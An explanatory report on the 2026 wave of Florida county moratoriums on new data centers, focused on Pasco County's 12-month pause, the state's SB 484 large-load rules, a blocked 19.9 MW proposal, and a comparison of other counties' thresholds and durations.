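# Florida's county data center moratoriums and Byron Donalds's opposition to a statewide pause

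## What is a large data center, and who decides whether one is built in Florida?

A data center is a building that mainly holds computers and the equipment to store, process and transmit digital information. Companies now propose much larger data centers than in the past, for artificial intelligence (AI), and each needs a lot of electricity and sometimes a lot of water. In 2026 some Florida counties and cities adopted moratoriums, which are temporary legal stops on accepting, processing or approving applications for data centers. Pasco County, north of Tampa, adopted one in July. Later that month Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman then running for governor, opposed a statewide pause. He is now the governor-elect.

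### Why the new ones are so large

Websites, bank payments and hospital records depend on servers, computers that supply data or processing to other computers. Some companies run data centers for their own use, while others rent space in a colocation center, where one owner houses many customers' equipment.

AI has added more demanding work to data centers. Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it, mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Thousands of GPUs may work on a single training job and exchange results constantly, so companies pack them close together. Answering users' requests with the finished model requires additional GPUs. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020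 and 2025, and by 2027 one server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024 and will use about 11.8 percent in 2030. The 2030 estimate ranges from 9.5 to 15.3 percent because nobody knows exactly how many AI chips companies will install or how heavily they will use them.

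The industry calls its biggest sites "hyperscale", a word with no single legal meaning. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, defines a hyperscale site as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. That minimum is smaller than most supermarkets, while some hyperscale sites cover a million square feet or more, so power is a more useful measure. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 MW, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment alone can draw about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects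 about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat and would fail without cooling. Lawson and colleagues estimate that cooling uses about 40 percent of a typical data center's electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the share at about 7 percent in efficient hyperscale centers and over 30 percent in less efficient ones. The IEA's low figure is probably the better guide for a new and very large site, since it describes that type of building, though Florida's heat will push the figure up.

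Cooling is also the main reason a data center needs water. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), systems that evaporate water use less electricity than air-cooled chillers, which use no water. A site that relies on evaporation needs more water in the hottest hours and months.

### What 50 megawatts amounts to

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), better known as SB 484, defines a "large load customer" as an electricity customer with an anticipated monthly peak of 50 MW or more at one location. The law defines a "large-scale data center" as a site with a data center and the same anticipated peak. The peak is the highest average over a 15-minute interval. All the tenants of a colocation center count together, so an owner cannot avoid meeting the definition by dividing a building among customers. Separate sites in different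 places do not count together, even when one company owns them all.

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, equal to 1,000 kilowatts (kW). A device that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. The average residential customer in Florida used 1,104 kWh a month in 2024, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration. For a site that draws 50 MW every hour of the year, the comparison runs as follows:

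- 50 MW × 1,000 = 50,000 kW
- 50,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 438 million kWh a year
- 1,104 kWh × 12 months = 13,248 kWh a year for one household
- 438 million ÷ 13,248 = about 33,000 households

This figure is the maximum for a site exactly at the legal threshold, because the threshold refers to peak demand and few sites run at their peak all year. A site that peaked at 50 MW but averaged 35 MW would use as much electricity as about 23,000 Florida households. Comparisons based on the national average give a higher figure, about 42,000 households for 50 MW, because the average U.S. home uses less electricity than the average Florida home.

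Florida has about 10.4 million residential electricity customers, so 33,000 households is roughly 0.3 percent of them. A single site of this size adds little to statewide demand, but it is a very large load for the substation and power lines that serve it.

### One project and the bodies that must agree

Suppose a company wants to build a 60 MW data center on pasture outside any city. No single body approves the whole project. The company needs permission to use the land and supplies of electricity and water, and it deals with different authorities for each. It may also need other permits, such as for stormwater or backup generators.

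The pasture is in an unincorporated area, meaning land outside any city, so the county controls its use. Under Florida Statutes' *Areas of authority under this act* (2024), a city plans for the land within its limits and the county plans for the rest. A city and a county can agree on joint arrangements, and a county with its own charter may have some authority over its cities if the charter grants it. Otherwise, a county's zoning and moratoriums apply only outside city limits. WUSF (2026), a Tampa public radio station, reported that Pasco County's moratorium would apply only to unincorporated areas.

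At the county level, the company starts with the comprehensive plan, the county's binding long-term plan for how owners may use land. It then turns to the land development regulations, the zoning and building rules that carry out the plan. Zoning divides the county into districts and lists the uses permitted in each. *Legal status of comprehensive plan* (Florida Statutes, 2025) requires both the zoning rules and the county's decisions on individual projects to be consistent with the plan. If an older zoning rule conflicts with a newer plan, the plan governs. A company that wants to build on a pasture may therefore need a plan amendment and a rezoning before the county reviews its building's design.

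An amendment takes several public hearings. In Alachua County, which includes Gainesville, the planning commission first holds a hearing and makes a recommendation (Alachua County, 2026). The county commission then holds a hearing on whether to send the amendment to state agencies for review, and another after the review on whether to adopt it. Commissioners generally consider traffic, utilities, the environment and how well the new use fits with its surroundings.

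If the county agrees, the company submits a site plan, which shows where the buildings, roads and drainage will go. The last step is the building permit, for which county staff check the construction drawings against the building code. The elected commissioners have the most freedom to refuse the project at the beginning; by the permit stage, the main question is whether the drawings comply with the rules.

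The company asks the local utility for electricity, as most data center developers do. Lawson and colleagues explain that a utility typically has a monopoly in its territory, and in return must serve the customers there and have a regulator approve its rates. A utility therefore has less freedom than a county to refuse the project, but it can greatly affect its timing. New power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center, and some utilities reportedly cannot take on new data centers until they have built more. The company could instead generate its own power on site, as Donalds has proposed that data centers do.

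The Public Service Commission (PSC) approves the rates of Florida's investor-owned electric utilities through tariffs, which are schedules of prices and conditions for each class of customer. SB 484 requires tariffs under which large load customers pay their own full cost of service. The PSC therefore helps determine what the company pays for its 60 MW and what guarantees it must give, but it does not decide whether a pasture is a suitable place for a data center.

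Water depends on the source. A company that wants to pump groundwater or draw from a river needs a consumptive use permit, which is state permission to withdraw water. A regional water management district or the state's Department of Environmental Protection issues it. For a large-scale data center the Florida Legislature set these conditions, among others:

- The use must be "reasonable-beneficial", a standard in Florida water law, and consistent with the public interest.
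- It must not interfere with any existing legal use of water or harm the area's water resources.
- Local zoning and the comprehensive plan must not prohibit it.
- The district or the department must hold a hearing before it approves the permit.

Under the zoning condition, a project that local zoning prohibits cannot get a water permit either. The district must also require a data center to use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, where a suitable supply reaches the property and its use is feasible. The staff summary in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* says districts are authorized to do this, but the enacted wording is "shall". *Florida Senate Bill 484*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, says it is uncertain how strictly the districts and the department will apply the water requirements.

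Many data centers never need such a permit because they buy water from a city or county system. The Congressional Research Service reports that public water systems supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that US data centers use on site. The conditions above apply to data centers that seek their own water allocation.

If the company planned for 40 MW instead of 60, the special tariff and water rules for large sites would no longer apply, but it would still need the county's permission to use the land.

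### What a moratorium is, and what it is not

A moratorium stops a project at the county approval stage and does not change the roles of the PSC or the water management district. Under Pasco's proposal, the county would accept no data center applications for 12 months, including those for building permits, site plans and rezonings (Vick, 2026, *Pasco County moves closer to data center moratorium*). Local governments usually adopt moratoriums to give themselves time to write rules before they have to apply them, and Pasco officials gave that reason for theirs, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County considers one year moratorium on data centers*. It is unclear whether Florida counties still have this power, because SB 180, a 2025 hurricane-recovery law, bars stricter local planning rules until October 1, 2027.

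A moratorium is temporary, though people often call it a ban. A permanent ban lasts until the county repeals it. Many of the residents at a Pasco meeting in June asked for a permanent moratorium, which would in effect have been a ban. A denial decides only one application for one piece of land, so another company can apply for the parcel next door the following week.

A county can also keep data centers out because its rules list no zone for them. Alachua County takes this position on large-scale data centers. Its code can allow an unlisted use that resembles a listed one, but the county considers these facilities too different in size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demands on public services. A company can still ask Alachua to amend its plan and code through the hearings described above. A county with a moratorium like Pasco's would not accept the application.

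A county can have a moratorium on data centers even when it already doesn't permit them. Pasco's development director, David Engel, confirmed in June that the county did not permit data centers of any size, according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Data center moratorium stays on track* (2026). The moratorium mainly stopped requests to change that.

The main dates in 2026 are these:

- **May 7:** Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 484, according to the bill history kept by the Florida Senate (2026).
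- **July 14:** Pasco's commissioners voted unanimously for a 12-month moratorium, as reported by Cotey (2026), in *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers*.
- **Late July:** Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium and proposed that data centers supply their own power and water.
- **November:** Florida voters elected Donalds governor.

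## What did Pasco County decide in July 2026?

On July 14, Pasco County commissioners voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for new data centers in unincorporated Pasco for 12 months. The county had no large data centers and no active application for one. The final vote came six weeks after the proposal.

### From proposal to vote

On June 2, the commissioners unanimously agreed to pursue a temporary freeze, which county staff had recommended, according to Cotey in *Pasco hits pause on data centers*. A large number of emails from residents led them to act sooner, but the commission's chairman, Jack Mariano, had raised the subject nearly four months earlier, when he contacted planning director David Engel from Washington to tell him that everyone there was talking about data centers.

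County administrator Mike Carabella gave the main reason for a pause, which was that Pasco's land development code did not really regulate data centers. He also mentioned electricity, water, noise and light pollution. Some officials were less worried than the residents. Mariano said people in the private sector had told him the problem was exaggerated, and Commissioner Seth Weightman told Tampa Bay 28 that data centers are part of the infrastructure behind everyone's online searches and shopping. According to Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers*, county tax collector Mike Fasano wanted officials to weigh any new revenue against the risk of higher electricity costs for consumers.

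On June 11 the proposal went to the Planning Commission, which advises the county commissioners on land use. Its members met in a packed courthouse in Dade City and voted to support the moratorium after three and a half hours, according to Cotey in *No data centers yet*. They spent much of that time discussing whether developers' lawyers could find loopholes in the proposal's wording, according to The Laker/Lutz News' *Pasco County leaders recommend moratorium on data centers* (2026).

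Some early news reports treated this recommendation as final, which dates Pasco's moratorium a month too soon. Newborn (2026), in *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County*, wrote the next morning that planners had passed a moratorium and that Pasco had joined the counties enacting one. The radio station WUSF corrected the story on June 23, and the new version, *A one-year moratorium may be coming for data centers in Pasco County* (2026), gives July 14 as the date of the final vote. Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium* attributed the June 11 vote to the county commissioners, who did not vote that day.

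The county commissioners held the first of two required hearings on June 16, in New Port Richey, and again did not vote. They also worried about loopholes. Weightman told staff that the language sounded "a little loose", and Commissioner Lisa Yeager wondered whether a developer could get a project through by calling it a data hub or a colocation facility. The county attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, replied that a project meeting the ordinance's definition could not get through, whatever it was called, Vick reported.

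Nearly two dozen residents spoke at the second hearing, in Dade City on July 14, and nobody expected a close vote. Mariano joked beforehand that the audience could simply wave in support. He called the moratorium "rock solid", but its standing under state law is less certain.

### What the moratorium stops

Cotey reported the terms that the commissioners adopted in July, and Vick described the draft they had discussed in June. Together the two accounts give these main terms:

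- The county will not process building permits, site plans or rezonings for new data centers. The June draft also covered amendments to the comprehensive plan.
- The pause is retroactive to May 27, the day the county first advertised the hearing.
- It does not apply to a server or computer room that is incidental to a site's main use.
- The commissioners can make an exception for a small data center, which may draw no more than 2.5 MW.

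The draft also covered "other large load customers". If the final version kept those words, the pause extends beyond data centers to other customers with a very high demand for electricity, such as some factories.

The retroactive date of May 27 extended the pause to cover the almost seven weeks before the commissioners voted. Without it, a developer who saw the notice in late May could have applied under the old rules before the vote. Pasco had planned to do the same in early 2022, when it was about to enlarge the area of a pause on new apartment applications. Manion (2022), in *Pasco moratorium area set to expand*, reported that the expansion would be retroactive to the date of the Planning Commission's hearing. The early start also leaves some doubt about when the data center pause ends. Its 12 months expire in late May 2027 if counted from May 27, or in mid-July 2027 if counted from the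 vote.

The exception for small data centers became much narrower as the ordinance developed. The June draft let the commissioners consider any data center that was not a large load customer, which meant a limit of 50 MW if the county was using the state's definition of that term. A later version set the limit at 10 MW, and on July 14 the commissioners reduced it to 2.5 MW.

A site that drew 2.5 MW all year would use as much electricity as about 1,650 Florida homes. Even a traditional data center draws much more than that, so Pasco's pause covers traditional data centers as well as the huge AI sites that caused most of the alarm.

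A project under the limit still needs approval. Under the June draft, the commissioners first had to find that it was a public necessity. They could then adopt or amend a development agreement, a contract between a local government and a landowner that sets the terms for a project. The agreement had to cover water use, energy consumption and noise, among other things. In July the commissioners added the disposal of electronic waste, such as worn-out servers, to these requirements.

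Engel had wanted flexibility from the start. On June 2 he told the commissioners that he hoped to separate small data centers that support local businesses from hyperscale sites that use a lot of resources and create few local jobs. His example was Speros, a biotechnology campus in Land O' Lakes with plans for 16 million square feet, which he said would need some data center support. The wording the county was considering then would have let the commissioners approve such a project if the electricity and water providers could handle the load.

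Speros's status under the final terms is less clear. A computer room that serves only the campus might be exempt from the moratorium as incidental to the campus's main use. A separate building that drew more than 2.5 MW would probably have to wait.

### The 19.9 MW proposal at Double Branch

David Miltenberger, founder and chief executive of Stellaris Data Centers, had a contract to buy land in Double Branch, a development near Interstate 75 and State Road 52. He planned to build a 19.9 MW data center of about 200,000 square feet in its industrial section. He told the Planning Commission that the data center would have no neighbors and would generate $3 million a year in county tax revenue.

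Miltenberger said he did not want to stop the moratorium. He asked the county to limit it to sites of 50 MW or more, which he said the state had banned. SB 484 sets special rules for sites of that size but does not ban them. He also suggested requiring data centers to be within 1,000 feet of an electrical substation, so that they could not appear in random places.

At the June 16 hearing he made two narrower requests, according to Tampa Bay Beacons. The county could exempt data centers under 50 MW that used less than a million gallons of water a year, or it could treat his building as a single pilot project under close county control.

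His estimates of the building's water use changed between the two hearings. On June 11 he said it would use about 300,000 gallons of drinking water a year, and about 10 million gallons in total including reclaimed water. Five days later he said his contractor had confirmed a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same cooling liquid. The building would then need no local water for cooling and about 200,000 gallons a year for its restrooms.

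The difference matters because the project would have failed his proposed million-gallon test on the June 11 total. That total is still only about 27,000 gallons a day, while residents told the commissioners that a hyperscale center with evaporative cooling uses one to five million, as reported in FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Pasco County data centers*.

Miltenberger did not persuade the audience. Residents talked over Miltenberger. They asked where the cooling chemicals would go and how often the operator would flush the system. Some suspected that a small building was a way to get permission for a larger one later.

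Engel's objection was about zoning. Double Branch is a master planned unit development, a zoning district in which the county approves a set of uses for one large project. Miltenberger had assumed a data center would qualify there as an industrial or light industrial use. He said he had negotiated for three months to get the site under contract and was shocked to learn of the moratorium.

Engel replied that Pasco did not permit data centers, so Miltenberger did not have the zoning. He said the county would refuse if Miltenberger applied for a building permit or a site plan the next day. The county code did not list data centers as a use in any zoning district and set no standards for them. Engel took this to mean that the county did not allow them, while Miltenberger took it to mean that general industrial zoning was enough.

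The moratorium made that argument moot for a year, since the county would not process an application under either reading. The project's 19.9 MW exceeds both the final 2.5 MW limit for the small data center exception and the earlier 10 MW limit. Miltenberger had a contract for the land but no county permit, and the county has frozen both approvals he would need, a site plan and a building permit. Engel confirmed on July 14 that the Double Branch project was "inside this moratorium and cannot proceed".

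The permanent rules may still allow the project. Engel told the Planning Commission in June that, based on his conversations with other planners and stakeholders, about 20 MW was the upper limit for an acceptable local data center. Below that size, he said, a data center can use a cooling system that needs less water, and it draws far less power than a hyperscale center. Miltenberger's project, which the moratorium now blocks, is just under that size. If the county adopted that limit, the project could qualify on size, but it would still have to meet any accompanying zoning and water rules.

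### What residents asked for

Almost everyone who spoke at the hearings wanted at least a pause, and many considered a year too short. Cindy Skarda, who lives in the Pasco city of San Antonio, favored a permanent ban. She pointed out at the June 11 hearing that the county was under an "Extreme Water Shortage" order. She said officials were asking her not to water her lawn while they considered allowing data centers that use huge amounts of water.

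Angela Rene Camenzuli asked in July for a moratorium of three to five years. She said a buyer had aggressively approached her family about selling its 100-acre farm for an AI data center, and she hoped a longer pause would discourage others. Jeff Roberts, a retired portfolio manager for U.S. Central Command, argued that Pasco should wait for the rush for hyperscale sites to settle, which he said could take three to five years. At the June 16 hearing, another resident accepted the 12-month moratorium but hoped the county would then adopt 12 more months.

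Other speakers focused on the rules that would follow. Doris Carroll, a registered nurse, asked the commissioners to require a formal health impact assessment before approving any data center. Marilyn Holleran, representing a Democratic environmental group, wanted climate studies, renewable energy and annual public reports on carbon emissions. David Hammond of Wesley Chapel suggested an industrial site away from homes and surrounded by trees. Under his plan, developers could not use the power grid or the aquifer and would have to supply their own clean power. Donalds proposed a similar idea for the whole state in July.

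Steinsnyder told the commissioners in June that local governments can generally adopt moratoriums of reasonable length, but that a permanent ban would be legally riskier for the county. In July he added that the moratorium could legally last only a year, though the commissioners could extend it in increments if they needed more time. A pause of three to five years would therefore require repeated votes, and opponents might be able to challenge each one.

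### The separate moratorium in Zephyrhills

The county's pause doesn't apply within city limits, so Zephyrhills, in eastern Pasco, adopted its own. The City Council discussed the measure on June 8 and unanimously gave it final approval on June 22, three weeks before the county's vote. Business Observer's *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers* gives June 8 as the approval date, but the council had then yet to hold a second reading.

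The Zephyrhills moratorium also lasts a year. The council president, Steven Spina, told Tampa Bay 28 that the city needed all the facts before making decisions about land and property rights, and that it wanted to be able to defend itself if sued. As in the county hearings, one resident welcomed the pause but wanted a permanent ban.

Tampa Bay 28 describes Zephyrhills's measure as a moratorium on "large-scale data centers". If the city is using the state's definition, the moratorium covers only data centers of 50 MW or more and is much narrower than the county's. It would then not cover a 19.9 MW building like Miltenberger's, although the building would still need the city's ordinary zoning approval.

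### The study that is supposed to follow

The county justified the year-long pause as time for research. Staff told the Planning Commission that they would study whether data centers fit with surrounding land uses, how the centers affect electricity, water, wastewater, noise and light, and which rules have worked elsewhere. They would also consider whether data centers belong in Pasco at all. Engel said his staff would then work with the county attorney's office on an ordinance to "regulate and/or prohibit" them, which leaves a ban possible despite Steinsnyder's caution.

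The only public sign of that work appears to be an outline, Pasco County's *Data Centers Report* (2026), which was among Putnam County's papers in July. It has headings but no findings. The planned report would describe the types of data center and their power and cooling needs, then cover health, noise, heat, vibration, emissions, electronic waste and the cost of grid improvements. A section on economics would cover property values, tax revenue and employment.

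The outline also lists groups the staff intend to consult, including three electricity providers (Tampa Electric, Duke Energy and the Withlacoochee River Electric Cooperative), the regional water management district and the county's utility department. For case studies, the staff plan to examine both failed and successful policies in three counties in each of ten areas, among them Florida, Virginia, Arizona and Maine. That is about 30 counties, a large task for one year. The outline has no heading for wildlife or flooding, which residents raised at the hearings, but the staff could cover both under environmental considerations.

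The county appears not to have produced any draft rules by early December. If the moratorium expires before the county adopts rules, its code will still not mention data centers, and Engel and Miltenberger could resume their disagreement over what that omission means.

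## How far have the pauses spread, and how do they differ?

By December 5, 2026, at least 12 of Florida's 67 counties had adopted a temporary pause on new data centers. The total is probably about 18, because a list compiled by Palm Beach County names five more, and Martin County voted in October for a pause that may still have needed a final vote. Most of the pauses last a year. They differ more in which data centers they cover. Some apply to buildings of any size, while others apply only to sites that would draw 50 MW or more.

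### From Citrus County to Orange County

Citrus County, on the Gulf coast north of Tampa, was among the first to adopt a pause. Residents packed the commission chambers to oppose a possible data center near the community of Holder, and the commissioners unanimously approved a yearlong freeze, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze on new AI data center*. Citrus County's *Notice of Hearing on Ordinance* (2026) had set the hearing for May 26. The freeze covers construction, expansion, rezonings and building permits. The company that wanted to rezone the Holder land later withdrew its applications, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Deltona Corporation has withdrawn its applications for land tied to future data*.

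In September 2025 the Miami company NextNRG announced a lease option on 1,600 acres somewhere in Nassau County, north of Jacksonville, and described part of the land as "ideal" for a hyperscale data center. County commissioners told their attorney on April 13 to draft a one-year moratorium, according to Jax Daily Record's *Nassau County pursuing 12-month moratorium on data center development*. They passed the measure on first reading in May and set the final vote for June 8, according to News4JAX's *Pass the moratorium* (2026). Later in June WOKV (2026), a Jacksonville radio station, reported that the county had approved it.

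Clay, Hernando and Lake counties all "advanced" 12-month moratoriums on June 23, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026). Hernando's vote was final, and it was 4-0 because one commission seat was vacant (Safuto, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*, 2026). Clay also adopted its ordinance that month. Its moratorium lasts twelve months, or less if new data center rules take effect sooner (Clay County, 2026).

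Lake County's dates are harder to reconcile. On October 27 its commissioners extended the pause by six months, through June 2027, according to WDBO's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). But in June 2026 reporters described a 12-month pause, which would have lasted until then anyway, so the county may have adopted a shorter one. The extension carries the pause past the next state legislative session, and one supporter worried that lawmakers might limit local control over data centers.

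Sarasota County's commissioners voted 5-0 on July 8 to stop accepting or reviewing data center applications for 12 months. The county had received none, although a company had asked about property along Cattleman Road, according to Business Observer's *Sarasota County bans data center applications for one year*. Michele Norton, the county's assistant planning director, said data center demand in Loudoun County, Virginia, rose from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2019 to more than 4 gigawatts in 2024. The Sarasota News Leader's *12-month freeze on any acceptance or approval of data center applications* (2026) reports a projection that demand there will exceed 11 gigawatts in coming years.

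Pasco County followed with a pause on July 14, and DeSoto County, inland from Sarasota, did the same on July 28. DeSoto's planning commission had recommended two years, but the county commissioners took their attorney's advice and limited the pause to one, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). Flagler County, on the Atlantic coast, adopted a one-year pause on August 3.

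The larger counties took longer. Palm Beach County's commissioners first voted for a pause in early July and adopted it unanimously on September 24, as Dorsainvil (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI data*. Leon County, which includes Tallahassee, unanimously approved an 18-month pause on large-scale data centers on October 13, according to Harter (2026) in *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*. Martin County's commissioners voted 4-0 for a temporary ban on October 27, after residents spoke against a proposed data center along western Kanner Highway. NewsRadio WIOD's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026) does not make clear whether that vote was final.

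Orange County, which includes Orlando, was planning a moratorium by mid-September (Pedersen, *Orange County plans a moratorium on AI data centers*, 2026). Its commissioners considered a 12-month pause on December 1 (WFTV, *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County*, 2026), and Schueler reported the next day that they had approved it (*Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

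Some of these counties, including Citrus, DeSoto and Palm Beach, were reacting to a particular project. Others, such as Sarasota and Pasco, had no active application. A pause is easier to adopt when no applicant is waiting for a decision, but it also blocks less development.

Cities have to decide for themselves, as Zephyrhills did in June. In Flagler, the commission chair, Leann Pennington, said she would "love to see" the city of Palm Coast join the county in doing research first. Palm Coast had recently approved a cable landing station, which connects undersea cables to networks on land. Sarasota's pause likewise leaves North Port to decide for itself. In Lakeland, a developer has proposed a hyperscale data center. It is unclear whether either North Port or Lakeland has adopted a pause.

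### Counties that had only begun

A vote to discuss or draft a moratorium stops nothing by itself, unless the county also freezes applications while it writes the ordinance. Several counties had taken only a preliminary step when local reporters covered them, and some may have gone further since:

- St. Johns County's commissioners agreed unanimously on June 16 to discuss a one-year pause at a later meeting, according to Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (2026).
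- Santa Rosa County, in the Panhandle, voted 3-1 on June 22 to have staff draft a 12-month pause, with two public hearings still to come. The one vote against came from Ray Eddington, who had said he would support a permanent ban, as Averhart (2026), in *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers*, reported.
- Manatee County's commissioners ordered a draft in late July. They wanted it to cover other facilities with heavy demands for electricity, water or wastewater service, as well as data centers.
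- Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, ordered a draft on August 5. Business Observer reported that the ordinance would take effect only after SB 180 expires in October 2027 or a court strikes it down. The sponsor, Donna Cameron Cepeda, had wanted a five-year moratorium until the county attorney briefed her on that law.

Hillsborough was more cautious than neighboring Pasco, which adopted a pause that took effect immediately. Both commissions considered the same state laws but reached different conclusions about the risk.

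### How Hernando's ordinance works

Hernando County, directly north of Pasco, adopted Ordinance 2026-15 (Hernando County, 2026). The ordinance is a good example of how these laws work because it covers both the ordinary case and the exceptions in detail.

Hernando County's commissioners base their pause on several findings. They found that Florida faced a sudden increase in pressure to build data centers, which the county had not anticipated, and that the county's existing rules did not adequately address data centers. They also found that nobody yet fully understood the combined effects on the county's water, wastewater and electricity systems. Because these findings describe a lack of knowledge and rules, they support a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. Another finding, that Hernando is not an "impacted local government" under state law, concerns the county's legal power to adopt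 a pause at all.

The ordinance freezes nearly every approval a data center would need in unincorporated Hernando, including amendments to the comprehensive plan, rezonings, divisions of land into lots, variances (permission to depart from a zoning rule) and building permits. It applies to expanding or modifying existing data centers as well as building new ones. The ordinance uses the state's general definition of a data center, which has no minimum size, although Safuto described the measure as a moratorium on large-scale data centers.

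The freeze lasts 365 days or until the commissioners adopt permanent rules, whichever comes first. They can extend it once, by up to 120 days, if they hold public hearings and find that the original problems remain and that the county is making reasonable progress on a specific plan to fix them. The ordinance took effect on June 24, 2026, when the Florida Department of State acknowledged receiving it, so the 365 days end about June 24, 2027. A full extension would last until about October 22, 2027, three weeks after SB 180's bar on stricter local planning rules is due to end.

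Applications that the county received before June 24 continue through the normal process. The ordinance also allows building permits for any data center that has final development plan approval, and it doesn't affect lawfully built data centers unless their owners want to expand them. A landowner who claims vested rights, meaning a protected right to continue under the earlier rules, can appeal a decision that the moratorium applies.

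Someone without such rights can still ask for an exception on the ground of "extraordinary hardship". The request costs $500 and goes to the commissioners in a quasi-judicial hearing, in which they have to decide on the evidence, somewhat as a court would. They may consider only these criteria:

- whether the applicant already had county permits or approvals for the project;
- whether the applicant had relied on those approvals to spend substantial money on physical work, such as grading or utility lines;
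- whether the applicant had relied on them to sign contracts to complete a building;
- whether the applicant had relied on them to take on loans that it cannot repay unless the project proceeds;
- whether the moratorium would expose the applicant to substantial liability to others, or prevent it from earning a reasonable return on the property.

Four of the five depend on earlier county approvals. A developer who has only a contract to buy land, as David Miltenberger had in Pasco, would have to rely almost entirely on the fifth. The exception mainly protects companies that the county had already encouraged to spend money.

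The commissioners directed their planning department to draft permanent rules during the pause, in consultation with other local governments and outside experts. They said they intended to adopt any such rules before the pause expires. The ordinance's stated purpose is to prepare rules on "permitting new data centers, if any", so the final rules could still exclude them. During the pause, the county can enforce the moratorium by suspending or revoking permits or by going to court.

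### Palm Beach County's narrower pause

Palm Beach County's pause also lasts up to a year and ends early if permanent rules take effect, but it covers far fewer projects. The county's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) explains that recent applications for large data centers had shown that the zoning code was inadequate. In July the commissioners voted 6-1 to have staff prepare an ordinance and immediately stopped developers from submitting new proposals, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County pumps breaks on data center proposals* (2026). That article describes a pause on all new data center applications, but the staff's draft limited it to sites with an expected peak of 50 MW or more, using the definition in SB 484.

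The draft stops the county from accepting, processing or approving zoning applications and comprehensive plan amendments for sites of that size. It exempts property damaged by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton. County staff estimated that the pause would prevent about two businesses a year from applying.

The counties also treat earlier applications differently. Hernando exempted any application received before its ordinance took effect. Palm Beach's draft would exempt only those that county staff had also found complete by its effective date. DeSoto exempted the pending rezonings for an 800-acre project. A July draft that appears to be Madison County's, posted with a meeting agenda by the river conservation group WWALS (2026), would freeze pending applications too. These differences matter mainly where developers have already filed.

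### The main pauses side by side

Palm Beach's staff report, dated August 6, lists ten other local governments with pauses. The list provides useful size thresholds but has at least one timing error. It includes Leon among the counties that had "already adopted" a moratorium, more than two months before Leon's commissioners approved theirs. It also omits several counties that had acted by then, including Hernando and Sarasota. The table below corrects the list and extends it to December 5, 2026. The terms in the last five rows come from Palm Beach's list, so those rows are less certain than the others.

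| County | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Data centers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus | Late May | 1 year | Any size |
| Nassau | June | 1 year | Any size |
| Clay | June 23 | 12 months | Any size |
| Hernando | June 23 | 365 days, plus up to 120 | Any size |
| Lake | Date unclear; extended October 27 | Through June 2027 | "Large-scale"; exact threshold unclear |
| Sarasota | July 8 | 12 months | No minimum reported |
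| Pasco | July 14 | 12 months | Any size, with exceptions possible up to 2.5 MW |
| DeSoto | July 28 | 1 year | No minimum reported |
| Flagler | August 3 | 1 year | Any size |
| Palm Beach | September 24 | 1 year | 50 MW or more |
| Leon | October 13 | 18 months | 50 MW or more |
| Martin | October 27, possibly not final | Unclear | Unclear |
| Orange | Start of December | 12 months | Unclear |
| Bay | By August | 6 months | 5 MW or more |
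| Holmes | By August | 1 year | 50 MW or more |
| Jackson | By August | 1 year | Any size |
| Walton | By August | 1 year | 50 MW or more |
| Miami-Dade | By August | Until the county adopts rules | Any size |

Most of the one-year pauses will expire between late May and late September 2027. If Bay County adopted its six-month pause by August, that pause will expire by early February unless the commissioners extend it. Leon County's pause will last until about April 2028.

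### What each threshold catches

Suppose three companies want to build data centers with peak demands of 2, 20 and 100 MW, and none has applied yet. If each ran at its peak all year, they would use about as much electricity as 1,300, 13,000 and 66,000 Florida homes. The smallest might serve local businesses, while the largest would be a hyperscale site.

| Where they apply | 2 MW | 20 MW | 100 MW |
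|---|---|---|---|
| Hernando or Flagler (any size) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Pasco (exceptions up to 2.5 MW) | Stopped, unless the commissioners make an exception | Stopped | Stopped |
| Bay (5 MW) | Not covered | Stopped | Stopped |
| Palm Beach or Leon (50 MW) | Not covered | Not covered | Stopped |

All of these pauses stop the 100 MW site. The choice of threshold matters most for the 20 MW project. Pasco's pause stopped an actual 19.9 MW proposal, which Palm Beach's would not have covered. Palm Beach's list gives Pasco's threshold as 2.5 MW, which makes the two rules look more alike than they are. A 2 MW project still needs an exception from the commissioners in Pasco, but only the ordinary approvals in Palm Beach.

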